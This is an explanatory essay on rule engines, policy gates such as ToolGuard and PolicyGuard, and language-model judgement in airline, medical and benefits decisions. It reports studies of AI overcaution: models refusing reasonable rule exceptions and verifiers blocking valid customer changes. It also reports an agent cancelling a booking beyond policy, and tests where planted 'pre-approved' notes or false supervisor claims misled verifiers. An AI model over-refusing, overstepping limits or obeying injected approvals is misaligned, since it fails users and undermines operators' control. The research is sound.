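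An assessor visited each person and filled in a long questionnaire, and about 60 of the answers affected the outcome. The tree first checked for conditions and treatments that usually require a lot of care. It then divided people by how much help they needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. This placed each person in one of 23 groups, and the state assigned a number of care hours to each group.

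Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of help a week until an assessment in 2016, after which she received 32, although her condition had not improved. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the assessor could not tell her why.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and the lawsuit revealed several errors. The state's software vendor had used a version of the tree that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The answers could also be misleading, as when one assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient was an amputee.

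Replaying these decisions would have reproduced the errors, because the faulty software treated the same answers the same way every time. Finding the coding mistakes required comparing the software with the tree it was supposed to implement, and only someone who knew the patient could have found the mistake about the amputee.

In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the method because the department had not properly notified the public and invited comments before adopting it. Patients therefore had no real chance to object to the rules in advance or to check how the state applied them. A notice listing the answers that counted, the group they led to and that group's hours would have given Dobbs something specific to challenge.

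## Inputs that fixed rules cannot classify

The Arkansas assessor's entry about the amputee's feet was valid but misdescribed the patient. Every rule engine and gate has a similar problem when the recorded facts do not settle a rule's condition, or when no rule covers the case. The answer may depend on what a customer meant, a vague word in the policy, an event nobody foresaw, or background knowledge that the rules leave out. The remedies differ. A company can redesign its website to record a customer's consent clearly, but it cannot write a rule for an event nobody has foreseen.

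### Meaning carried by conversation

Suppose an airline's agent has listed the details of a $400 flight change, and the customer replies, "Fine, whatever gets me home." The policy requires explicit confirmation before any change. A gate that reads only the tool call receives the booking number, the new flight and the price. It would receive the same values if the customer had replied, "Let me ask my wife first," so it must either allow both calls or block both, and it gets one of them wrong.

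Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, work out how much accuracy such a gate loses. Let A be the proposed call, H the conversation and earlier tool results, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. If a gate has to estimate that probability from A alone, its average squared error is at least

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The term on the left is the uncertainty that would remain even after reading the whole conversation. The term on the right measures how much p varies between conversations that end in the same call, and it is the price of not reading them.

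If half the conversations behind a given call contain a clear "yes" and half a clear "no", p is always 1 or 0. The left term is then zero and the right term is 0.25, because the gate's best estimate is always 50%. More computation would not help, because the gate's input does not contain the answer. The formula does not show that a model given the whole conversation would read it correctly.

### Vague words and unforeseen cases

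In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, so it falls in what Hart called the rule's core. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in the "penumbra", where the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether the ban applies. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) compares this with baldness, since some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and others one would hesitate to call bald. Some rules have almost no core, such as a traffic law that requires only "reasonable" and "prudent" driving.

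The person who drafts a rule can foresee doubts about what a vague term covers. An airline that promises a meal after a "long delay" knows that someone will ask whether two hours counts, so it can write "three hours or more" instead. A computer can then apply the rule, but the airline has to accept that a traveller delayed by two hours and fifty-nine minutes gets no meal.

Friedrich Waismann, the philosopher who introduced the idea of "open texture", meant that even a precise term can become unclear when something unexpected happens. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Nobody would know what to call it, and a more careful definition would not have helped, because nobody would have thought to mention explosions. Lawyers often use Hart's phrase "open texture" for vagueness in general. Schauer points out that this is not what Waismann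 meant, and that Hart's wording helped to blur the two meanings.

A cut-off can therefore settle a doubt the developer foresees, but the developer can only prepare for unforeseen ones by providing a fallback, such as a "no rule fits" result that triggers escalation. MYCIN, the expert system for infections, had a crude version of this. It was completed before scientists understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when a user entered a new bacterium. That was unhelpful, but the physician at least learned that the program could not handle the case.

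A clear rule can also give a bad result, but then the question is who may grant an exception, not what the rule means.

### MYCIN and cholera

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, used MYCIN to show what happens when a program lacks background knowledge. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs separate treatment.

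MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but they could not represent death, so no rule could compare the length of the treatment with how long the patient had to live. The user would have seen no warning. The bacterium was on MYCIN's list and every condition in the relevant rules had a value, so even an engine that keeps "unknown" as a separate value would have given the same advice.

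An airline could make a similar mistake with a rule that puts stranded travellers on the next flight with a free seat. Suppose that flight leaves in two days, and a traveller has mentioned having only one day's insulin. A rule engine that checks only seats and fares will book the flight. A language model that reads the message may well detect the problem, which is a good reason to keep a model involved even where a rule engine decides.

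McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. When an agent carries out a recommendation itself, there may be no such user.

### ToolGuard and over-blocking

Developers have tried both to write code for as much of a policy as possible and to have a second model read the conversation. ToolGuard, from IBM Research, takes the former approach. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe how it turns a written policy into checks:

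1. A language model finds the policy sentences that apply to each tool and writes example requests that comply with them or break them.
2. A model turns each example into a test.
3. A model writes the checking code, called a guard, and revises it until it passes all the tests or runs out of attempts.
4. When the agent is in use, the guard runs before the tool. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and returns an explanation.

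When Zwerdling and colleagues ran the guards against 61 human-written tests, the best set passed 82% on average across the tools, or 75% when a model also chose the policy sentences. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on those they should have refused. Faulty code stopped some guards before they could approve anything.

Even so, the guards raised an agent's pass^1 from 0.450 to 0.685 and its pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500. But this test used only the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, where a guard that refuses too much does little harm. How the guards treat ordinary customers matters because ToolGuard has since become a component in Langflow, a tool for building agents, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*.

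Kang and colleagues tested this on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The agent should refuse in 24 of them and make a change in the other 26 after following the right procedure. They generated a new set of guards with GPT 5.4, using a list of policy sentences that people had prepared. They then compared ToolGuard with their own system, PolicyGuard.

### PolicyGuard: a model that reads the conversation

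PolicyGuard places a second model, the verifier, between the agent and its tools. Calls that only read data skip the verifier. When the agent proposes a change, the verifier receives the call, the full policy, the conversation with its tool results, and a checklist for that tool. For a new booking, the checklist covers whether the agent searched for flights, offered insurance, and got a "yes" after showing the full details. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. After a block, it sends the agent one to three sentences on what is missing and what to do next.

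The checklist is advice, and the airline's policy takes precedence if they disagree, which matters because a language model wrote the checklist. Kang and colleagues compared it with the 43 requirements they found in the policy and judged that it stated 34 exactly, stated 8 partly and omitted one. It left out the ban on changing cabin once the customer has flown part of the trip. It also gave some passengers three free bags instead of four.

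Each agent attempted every task four times, with the same model acting as agent and verifier. The table gives pass^4 and the number of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

| Agent and check | pass^4 | Tasks that call for refusal (24) | Tasks that call for a change (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, no check | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4, ToolGuard | 0.52 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
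| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no check | 0.72 | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no check | 0.48 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ToolGuard | 0.44 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

ToolGuard hurt Sonnet most because that agent already refused almost everything it should. With ToolGuard, Sonnet made one more correct refusal and eight fewer legitimate changes. A better agent gains less from a check and can lose more to over-blocking. On the 26 tasks that called for a change, ToolGuard blocked 161 of the 219 changes that GPT 5.4 proposed, while PolicyGuard blocked 95 of 233. Some of these blocks were right, since an agent can propose the correct change before asking for confirmation.

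Code does not have to over-block this badly, since Hong and colleagues found no loss of task success with human-written checks. The two papers on ToolGuard also disagree about whether its guards can read the chat history. Zwerdling and colleagues list it as an input, while Kang and colleagues state that the guards have no access to it. The result for Sonnet may therefore reflect this set of generated guards more than generated code in general.

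PolicyGuard raised pass^4 for all three agents, almost entirely through better refusals. Across the three agents, 20 tasks succeeded only with PolicyGuard and 5 succeeded only without it. This difference is statistically significant, but the small gain on legitimate changes is not. The improvement was tiny outside the airline tasks. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard added one success in 114 retail tasks and one in 114 telecom tasks.

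In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues tested how much the verifier depends on the conversation between the customer and the agent. They used a version that had the policy but no checklist, and gave it only the tool calls and their results. GPT 5.4 made four attempts at each of the 26 tasks that called for a change, and the verifier approved no legitimate change in any of the 104 runs. With the conversation restored, 26% of the runs succeeded.

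The verifier's instructions partly explain the zero. They require it to treat a required step as not done without evidence, so it has to block when it cannot find the customer's "yes". With the opposite instruction, it might have approved everything, but it still could not have distinguished customers who agreed from those who didn't.

Reading the conversation was not enough by itself, either. With the conversation but no checklist, the verifier model blocked too much, as code can, and cut the number of change tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts from five to two.

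Kang and colleagues also had the agent review its own proposed change with the same policy and checklist. This raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 for a separate verifier. The verifier used the same model as the agent, so a fresh call used only for checking seems to help.

### The verifier's mistakes, delay and cost

PolicyGuard uses one fallible model to check another, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. They describe two calls that the verifier wrongly approved. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, when the balance was too low. In the other, it accepted a claim that a flight existed on the requested date. The airline's software rejected both calls, so neither did any harm. It could catch these errors because balances and flights are on record, but it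 would not have caught a mistake about whether the customer had agreed.

The verifier also blocked valid changes by applying the rules too literally, a mistake that a model reading the conversation is supposed to avoid. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." With Gemini as the verifier, PolicyGuard rejected this because it was not the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard but in only one with it. In another task, the customer had already declined insurance, but the verifier still required a formal offer stating the price and benefits. The number of successful attempts fell from four to two.

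A dishonest customer can try to mislead the verifier too. In one test, the simulated customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. PolicyGuard's score on the 24 refusal tasks fell from 24 to 21, compared with 18 for the agent alone. In another test, the researchers planted a false "pre-approved" note about the account in the tool results. PolicyGuard then handled 22 of the tasks correctly in all four attempts, compared with 16 for the agent alone.

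Every proposed change requires an extra model call, which adds only one or two cents per conversation. But the average task took 13 seconds longer with GPT 5.4, 19 with Sonnet and 45 with Gemini, including the extra conversation after a block. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier removed almost all the delay for GPT 5.4 but cut the gain in pass^4 from 12 points to 6.

Like other gates, the verifier checks the agent's actions but not its promises. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a later verifier that follows the whole procedure. It turns the policy into a graph of steps, tracks several open requests and directs the agent to the next required step, including steps outside any guarded action. The paper reports an average gain of 20 points in pass^4.

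A gate makes a model's mistakes binding, as in PM-Bench, so it makes sense to use a model only for requirements that code cannot check. The number of such requirements depends on how one counts them.

### Two thirds out of reach, or 74% enforceable?

Kang and colleagues concluded that a guard that reads only a call's arguments cannot enforce 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy, or 67%, which leaves about a third that it can. Hong and colleagues concluded that code could enforce far more of the same policy, 42 of 51 requirements, or 82%. Across all three benchmarks they studied, the figure was 74%.

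Most of the disagreement comes from what each study allows the gate to do. Kang and colleagues put a requirement out of reach if checking it takes either the conversation or the result of a database lookup. Their list shows which requirements need which:

| What it takes to check the requirement | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | 14 | At most five passengers per booking |
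| A lookup in the airline's records, but not the conversation | 10 | No flight changes on a basic economy ticket |
| The conversation, sometimes with a lookup as well | 19 | Explicit "yes" before any change |

A gate that can look up a booking can therefore check 24 of the 43, or 56%. Hong and colleagues allow such lookups. ToolGuard's guards also query the airline's database before returning a decision, although Kang and colleagues describe ToolGuard as checking only arguments. The two-thirds figure applies to a weaker gate than the one they tested.

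Some of the remaining 19 requirements involve the conversation but don't require understanding language. The policy forbids the agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, and code can check that from the format of the output. The policy also prescribes the exact message to send when the agent transfers a customer to a person, so code can send it.

The rest of the gap comes from redesign. Kang and colleagues list what a gate can verify in the existing chat. Hong and colleagues list what code could enforce if engineers were free to change the software, and they include confirmation requests that come from code instead of the model. The two lists don't match item by item because one divides the policy by sentence and the other by separate requirement, but they don't contradict each other. Code can enforce much more of this policy if the company is willing to change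 how customers give their answers.

### How a confirmation button creates a fact

In a chat, a customer's consent is a matter of interpretation. With a button, it becomes an entry in the fact store:

1. The model proposes a flight change.
2. The program holds the call and shows the customer the new flight and price. It takes these from the call's arguments, not from the model's description of them.
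3. The customer presses "Confirm" or "Cancel".
4. The program records the choice with the customer's login, the exact arguments and the time.
5. The gate allows the call only if it matches a recorded confirmation, and then marks that confirmation as used.

The gate's decision no longer depends on what "Fine, whatever gets me home" means. If the model changes the flight after the customer has pressed the button, the arguments no longer match what the customer confirmed, and the gate blocks the call. MYCIN's designers avoided the same problem by restricting what users could enter. McCarthy notes that the program wrote full sentences, but users could reply only with single words or standard phrases.

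Agent software already supports such pauses. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends pausing an agent before actions such as cancellations and edits until a person or a policy approves them. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the code an agent has written for sensitive tools and waits for approval before running it. Both systems can also approve an action automatically, so a record marked "approved" is evidence of consent only if it shows who approved the action.

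Once consent is on record, very strict gates can use it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove that their gate applies them exactly as defined. If the gate cannot evaluate a rule, it refuses the call. On τ²-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the written rules forbade, while guarded agents made none, with no significant change in task success. The proof does not cover whether a customer understood what the button meant.

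Other requirements can become recorded facts in the same way:

| Requirement | Question in a chat | Fact after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the customer's ID | Did the customer give it, and is it theirs? | The account that is logged in |
| Offer travel insurance | Was "not this time" an answer to the offer? | The box the customer ticked |
| Obtain the reason for a cancellation | Does "my sister is in hospital" count as a change of plan? | The reason chosen from a menu |
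| Add only the bags the customer asked for | How many bags is "the usual"? | The number entered |

### What the redesign loses

Buttons may not let customers say what they want to say. For example, a customer might agree to a new flight "as long as we still sit together". In a chat, a model can check the seats before going ahead. If the only buttons are "Confirm" and "Cancel", the customer must accept without the condition or give up. If the program also accepts typed replies, somebody has to interpret them, which is the problem the buttons were meant to avoid.

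A menu makes customers classify their own cases. A traveller whose sister is in hospital has to choose between "change of plan" and "other" without knowing how the airline uses those words or that a refund may depend on the choice. If the traveller misunderstands the menu and picks "change of plan", the trace will record the choice but not the misunderstanding, which a person reading the conversation might have noticed.

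Pressing a button is also weaker evidence of consent than it seems. People who see a confirmation box before every small change soon press the button without reading, much as staff tire of approving an agent's actions. A single confirmation for several changes would be less tiresome, but the program would have to list them all clearly. A customer on the telephone has no button to press. The airline could send a link or ask the caller to press a key, but some callers will find either difficult.

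Some requirements change their meaning when code enforces them. Hong and colleagues discuss a flight-booking agent that, under its policy, should ask for the customer's details before the trip details. Using a separate agent for each stage would enforce this order, but the airline would have to rebuild the system, and a customer who began with "I need to get to Denver on Friday" might have to repeat it later.

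Compensation is harder still, because the agent may offer it only on request. Hong and colleagues suggest a rule that requires the customer to type an exact word. A "Request compensation" button would catch customers who never type that word, but showing it to every customer comes close to making the offer that the policy forbids.

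## Exceptions to rules and who may grant them

Sometimes everyone agrees on what a rule means and that it covers the case, but following it still seems wrong. Suppose a shopper buying flour for a friend's birthday cake has promised to spend at most $10, but the cheapest bag in the shop costs $10.01. If the friend had said "or a few cents more", a rule engine could apply that exception like any other condition. Without that exception, somebody has to decide whether to set the limit aside, and it isn't obvious that the shopper is entitled to do so.

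The evidence so far is discouraging for companies that hope a language model will use common sense in cases where a rule engine cannot.

### People and models on the same ten cases

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to depart from it. Each scenario had six levels of severity, making 60 versions. In the flour scenario, for example, the price ranged from $10.01 to $25. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States responded online to all ten scenarios, each at a randomly chosen level. They answered yes or no and explained why.

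| Case | People who made the exception |
|---|---|
| The flour costs one cent more than the friend's limit | 92.3% |
| Someone has fainted on the pavement beyond a red light, and there are no other cars | 83.3% |
| A family's income is $1 over the limit for immediate food aid | 79.1% |
| A customer returns a shirt that arrived torn, but the policy requires its original condition | 72.7% |
| A pizza customer lives 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
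| A pizza customer lives 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

The researchers asked 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same questions, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People were more lenient when the breach was smaller, but in many scenarios the models refused almost every time, whatever the size of the breach. The OpenAI models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, the Claude models in 58, the Llama models in 55 and the Gemini models in 48.

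A rule engine would also have refused to buy the flour, so replacing the engine with a model does not by itself bring flexibility, and the company loses the assurance that identical cases will get identical results. The model may even be flexible in the wrong places, as when the airline agent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues cancelled a booking as a goodwill gesture. A model can also be more lenient with someone who tells a good story than with someone who states the facts plainly.

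The majority's answer is not necessarily right. The participants had nothing at stake, and trained staff might follow the policy more closely. The participants also had to answer yes or no, when the obvious thing to do about the flour is to ring the friend. GPT-4o, one of the models that refused to buy it, suggested telling the friend about the price, but the study counted this as an ordinary refusal.

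*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which models judged whether someone had broken a rule. At least some of the models considered both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people do. But a model may recognise a rule's purpose without deciding to depart from the rule, so the earlier study does not show that models cannot see the point of a rule.

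### Attempts to make models more flexible

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, telling four models to reason within an ethical framework, made little difference. Under virtue ethics, GPT-4o's refusal rates still differed significantly from people's in all but two versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in all but eight. The models mostly gave new justifications for the same answer. For example, GPT-4o argued from consequences that the friend might be upset about the extra cent, and from virtue that overspending would be a minor breach of integrity.

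Step-by-step reasoning slightly narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of versions with a significant difference fell from 60 to 51, but the researchers made only ten requests per version in this test, compared with 1,000 in the original, and small samples make real differences harder to detect.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The examples were the participants' yes-or-no answers, with or without their explanations. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

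| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

After training on explanations, GPT-4o almost always bought the flour, with comments such as "It's only a penny more". The paper concludes that a model has to learn how people decide and not only what they decide. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, since it did better with 50 explained answers than with 303 unexplained ones, but Gemini did slightly better without the explanations. The GPT-4o figures also cover different sets of scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data.

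The last row is the most useful, because in the middle two rows the models had already seen how people answered the same scenario. Training on one scenario evidently carried over to others. The models' refusal rates also matched people's better with the correct severity levels than when the researchers shuffled them, so the models had not simply become more lenient.

Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, looked for a cheaper remedy that needs no training. A standard prompt takes the model through four steps:

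1. Separate the user's goal from the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, which protects safety or a legal or ethical duty, or as a soft guideline, such as a budget.
3. Compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it.
4. Decide, and justify the decision.

In one scenario, an employee needs a laptop that costs $1,501.50, and the budget is $1,500. GPT-4o refused to buy it when asked directly. When the prompt included the four steps, it classified the budget as a soft guideline and bought the laptop. Over 20 scenarios, GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 19 with the four steps, 16 without them and 15 when told only to think step by step.

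A difference of three scenarios could easily be chance, and Khan also chose the expected answers. In the one miss, a user wanted to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The expected answer was yes, but the model refused on safety grounds. Khan defends the refusal as the better decision, which implies that the answer key was wrong. The prompt also lets the model decide which rules allow exceptions. A company that knows which of its limits are firm could label them itself.

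The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a replication of the exceptions study on 2026 models. Current models may well be more flexible, but whether a company should want that depends on the rule.

### One dollar over the income limit

The food aid scenario is the closest of the ten to a high-stakes decision. A family with a gross monthly income of $151 applies for help. A counsellor can give a family food stamps the same day if its income is $150 or less. Otherwise, the benefits can take up to 45 days to arrive.

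The argument for an exception is that the limit exists to identify families who cannot wait, and a one-dollar difference gives the counsellor almost no evidence about whether this family can. Wrongly refusing them could leave them short of food for weeks, while wrongly approving them would cost the agency an early payment.

But the exception creates a problem of equal treatment. If real counsellors approved it at the same 79.1% rate, about one in five families with the same income would be refused food stamps because of which counsellor they saw. A model that matched people's refusal rates perfectly would have the same fault, so the measure of success in the fine-tuning experiments is a poor target for a benefits agency. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer would remove most of this variation, but it would then nearly always approve at $151 or nearly always refuse, which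 amounts to a new, unpublished limit.

A fixed limit also lets families predict the decision from a payslip, and lets an auditor check it by comparing two numbers. To check an exception, an auditor needs to know what hardship the counsellor saw and whether other families with the same hardship got the same treatment.

Families who learn that a counsellor can waive the limit also have a reason to plead, and those who plead best may not be those in greatest need. Language models have become better at resisting pressure, but they still give way fairly often. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) describes short conversations in which a user pushes a model to give in, such as by begging for a backdated doctor's note or insisting angrily that five times nine is 54. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) summarises the results for 38 models. The oldest third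 of the models gave way in 43% of the conversations, and models released since mid-2025 in 23%. None of these conversations was about benefits, but a model that waived an income limit in even a small share of cases would soon attract people who had heard about it.

### When the content of a rule is settled

Lawyers know this dispute as the choice between rules and standards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the lawmaker decides how fast is too fast before anyone drives, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides that afterwards, in each case.

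A rule therefore costs more to create and less to apply. With invented figures, suppose an agency spends $60,000 on working out a good income limit and then $2 on applying it to each family, while judging each family's need individually costs $14 and requires no preparation. The rule saves $12 per family, so it pays for itself after

60,000 / (14 − 2) = 5,000 families

A busy agency may see that many in a few weeks. For a situation that comes up twice a year, individual judgement would be cheaper. A language model could lower the cost of individual judgement to a few cents, which would change this comparison, but only if its judgements were reliable enough.

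Kaplow also separates the timing of a rule from its level of detail. The family with the extra dollar is in trouble because the limit is crude, not because the agency set it in advance. The agency could write a more detailed rule, also in advance, that takes account of young children or savings. Raising the limit to $160 would only move the problem to the family with $161. With a sliding scale, on which each extra $10 of income adds a few days to the wait, no single dollar would add 45 days.

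No rule can be detailed enough to cover every family, so someone still has to handle the ones its writers did not foresee.

### Anthropic's conditions for firm rules

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, generally favours judgement over rules. It compares Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist, and argues that rules imposed without explanation can have unwanted side effects. For example, a model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where that doesn't help the person, may learn more broadly to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. In its announcement of the document, Anthropic says it keeps absolute prohibitions for a few especially high-stakes behaviours, because they make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable.

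The constitution gives three conditions under which firm rules make most sense, one of which is that errors are severe enough to make predictability critical. A mistake in the food aid case can do serious harm, but the worse mistake is a wrongful refusal, and a firm limit makes that refusal predictable without preventing it. Anthropic warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

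Firm rules also make sense where individual judgement may not be robust enough. That is clearly true of the models in the exceptions study, which refused almost everything before fine-tuning. Another case is where the absence of firm rules would reward manipulation, as it would when immediate benefits are on offer. The agent can check the $151 against a payslip, but it may be unable to check a claim that the fridge is empty.

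Two of the three conditions therefore favour a firm limit for the agent, but they don't require the agency to rule out exceptions. The constitution suggests how an agent might behave in between. Claude should generally follow a company's instructions, even unexplained ones, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee given this instruction would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply.

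An income limit passes that test easily. A new employee at the benefits office would not waive the limit alone, but might well take the family's file to a supervisor. A rule engine can allow for this, as Sergot and colleagues showed with the minister's discretion over citizenship. The agency could add the predicate "a supervisor has waived the limit". Once a supervisor had done so, the engine would approve the family, and the trace would show who made the exception. The agent would not need the power to grant exceptions, but it would need to notice reliably when to ask for one.

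### When an agent should ask

Handing over a case costs a reviewer's time, so it is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to be wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, W the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review. Acting alone costs (1 − p)W on average, and asking costs R, so the agent should ask when

p < 1 − R/W

If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask for one whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

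*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether models behave this way. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, then chose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a person. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple forecast for that kind of case. GPT-5-mini acted on its prediction half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, barely better than chance. GPT-5-nano did so only when the stated accuracy reached 91%. Model size did not explain the differences, and most models overestimated their own accuracy.

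Telling GPT-5-mini that an error costs four times as much as a review, and letting it reason more, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model to work through the costs made its choices almost perfect. But that model took the accuracy from the prompt and did a short calculation that ordinary code could do. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

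Even a perfectly calibrated confidence threshold would not flag the family with $151. The model can assign high confidence to the answer that 151 is more than 150 and that the rule requires a wait. Any doubt should be about whether the rule ought to apply, which confidence in that answer doesn't measure. The agency has to define other triggers, such as an income close to the limit, a risk of serious harm, or a request for an exception.

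### A minimum level of scrutiny

Fixed rules can apply such triggers without depending on the model's willingness to ask. In this arrangement, the rules set a minimum level of scrutiny for each case. The model may propose more, but code ignores any proposal for less:

final level = the stricter of the model's proposal and the minimum

For food aid, a rule could send every refusal within $10 of the income limit to a caseworker. A model might add a case to the caseworker's list that no income rule would catch, such as a family with $190 whose letter mentions that the baby formula has run out. The model could not remove the family with $151 from the list, no matter how high its confidence score for the refusal.

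Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti tested this design in *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (*Algorithms*, 2026), on the task of setting up accounts for new contact-centre staff. Each case needed standard treatment, enhanced treatment or a person's approval. Approval was mandatory for managers and contractors with high data access. If several rules applied, the strictest set the minimum treatment. If the model's reply was unusable, code used the decision the rules gave.

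The test used 166 synthetic staff profiles, which the company had checked for realism. Of these, 43 required approval.

| Method | Required approvals requested (of 43) | Unnecessary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 | 8 |

With the minimum, recall, the share of required approvals that the system requested, rose from 0 to 1.0 for Qwen2.5. Without it, the model gave all 43 sensitive profiles enhanced treatment, one level below human approval, so it had apparently detected the risk. Its accuracy on whether a person had to approve was still 74% because most profiles needed no approval, so an agency that looked only at accuracy could miss the failure.

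The minimum also improved stability. With it, Qwen2.5 assigned the same level in all three runs for every profile, compared with 73% of profiles without it. Most of that consistency came from the rules, which in one run raised the model's proposal for 143 of the 166 profiles.

Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect recall follows from the design, because the same policy supplied both the minimum and the correct answers. The models working alone had never seen the policy, so Qwen2.5's score of zero doesn't show that it would disobey a policy it had read. Both models were small and dated from 2024. A bigger problem is that the rules alone got every approval right, so the experiment gives no evidence that a model's freedom to ask for more scrutiny is worth having. Llama 3.1 used that freedom only to refer cases that didn't need human review. The minimum cannot remove these false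 alarms, so their drop from ten to eight must be variation between runs.

The value of that freedom would have to come from cases like the one with the baby formula, where the important fact is in a letter and not in the rules. The onboarding study used only structured data and had no such cases. As with any rule, the guarantee also fails if a model gets the facts wrong, for example by recording $151 as $251.

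A stricter decision can also cause harm. Waiting for approval is usually safe for a new employee's account, but the wait itself may harm a family without food. The agency therefore has to set a deadline for the review and decide what the family receives in the meantime.

### More cases than reviewers can read

About a quarter of the onboarding profiles needed approval. At the same share, an agency with 1,000 applications a day would have about 260 cases to review. Two reviewers working eight hours each would have less than four minutes per case. False alarms at Llama 3.1's rate would add about 48 cases and cut the time to roughly three minutes.

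Reviewers in a hurry are likely to accept whatever the system recommends. Pacella and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice even when it is wrong. They recommend that the screen show when the rules have overridden the model, so that the reviewer doesn't treat the model's confidence as authoritative. That may help, but it doesn't give the reviewer more time.

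Calculations of when to escalate often leave this problem out. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, weighs the cost of reviewers' time against the cost of undetected errors, but counts an error as caught once it reaches a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for an imperfect reviewer. It concerns a junior AI agent that can pass work to a senior one, but the reasoning applies to people too. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold, once the agent has finished its own work, becomes

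p < q − R/W

If the reviewer is always right and an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%, as before. It falls to 65% if the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and to 45% if the reviewer is right 70% of the time. Sending more cases to the same staff can therefore be counterproductive, because each extra case leaves less time for the others and makes every review less reliable.

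An agency can hire more reviewers or reserve review for the cases where a mistake would do most harm. If the traces show that supervisors waive the limit for nearly every family within $5 of it, the agency can also write that exception into the rule. Those families then no longer wait for a supervisor, and supervisors have more time for cases the agency did not foresee.
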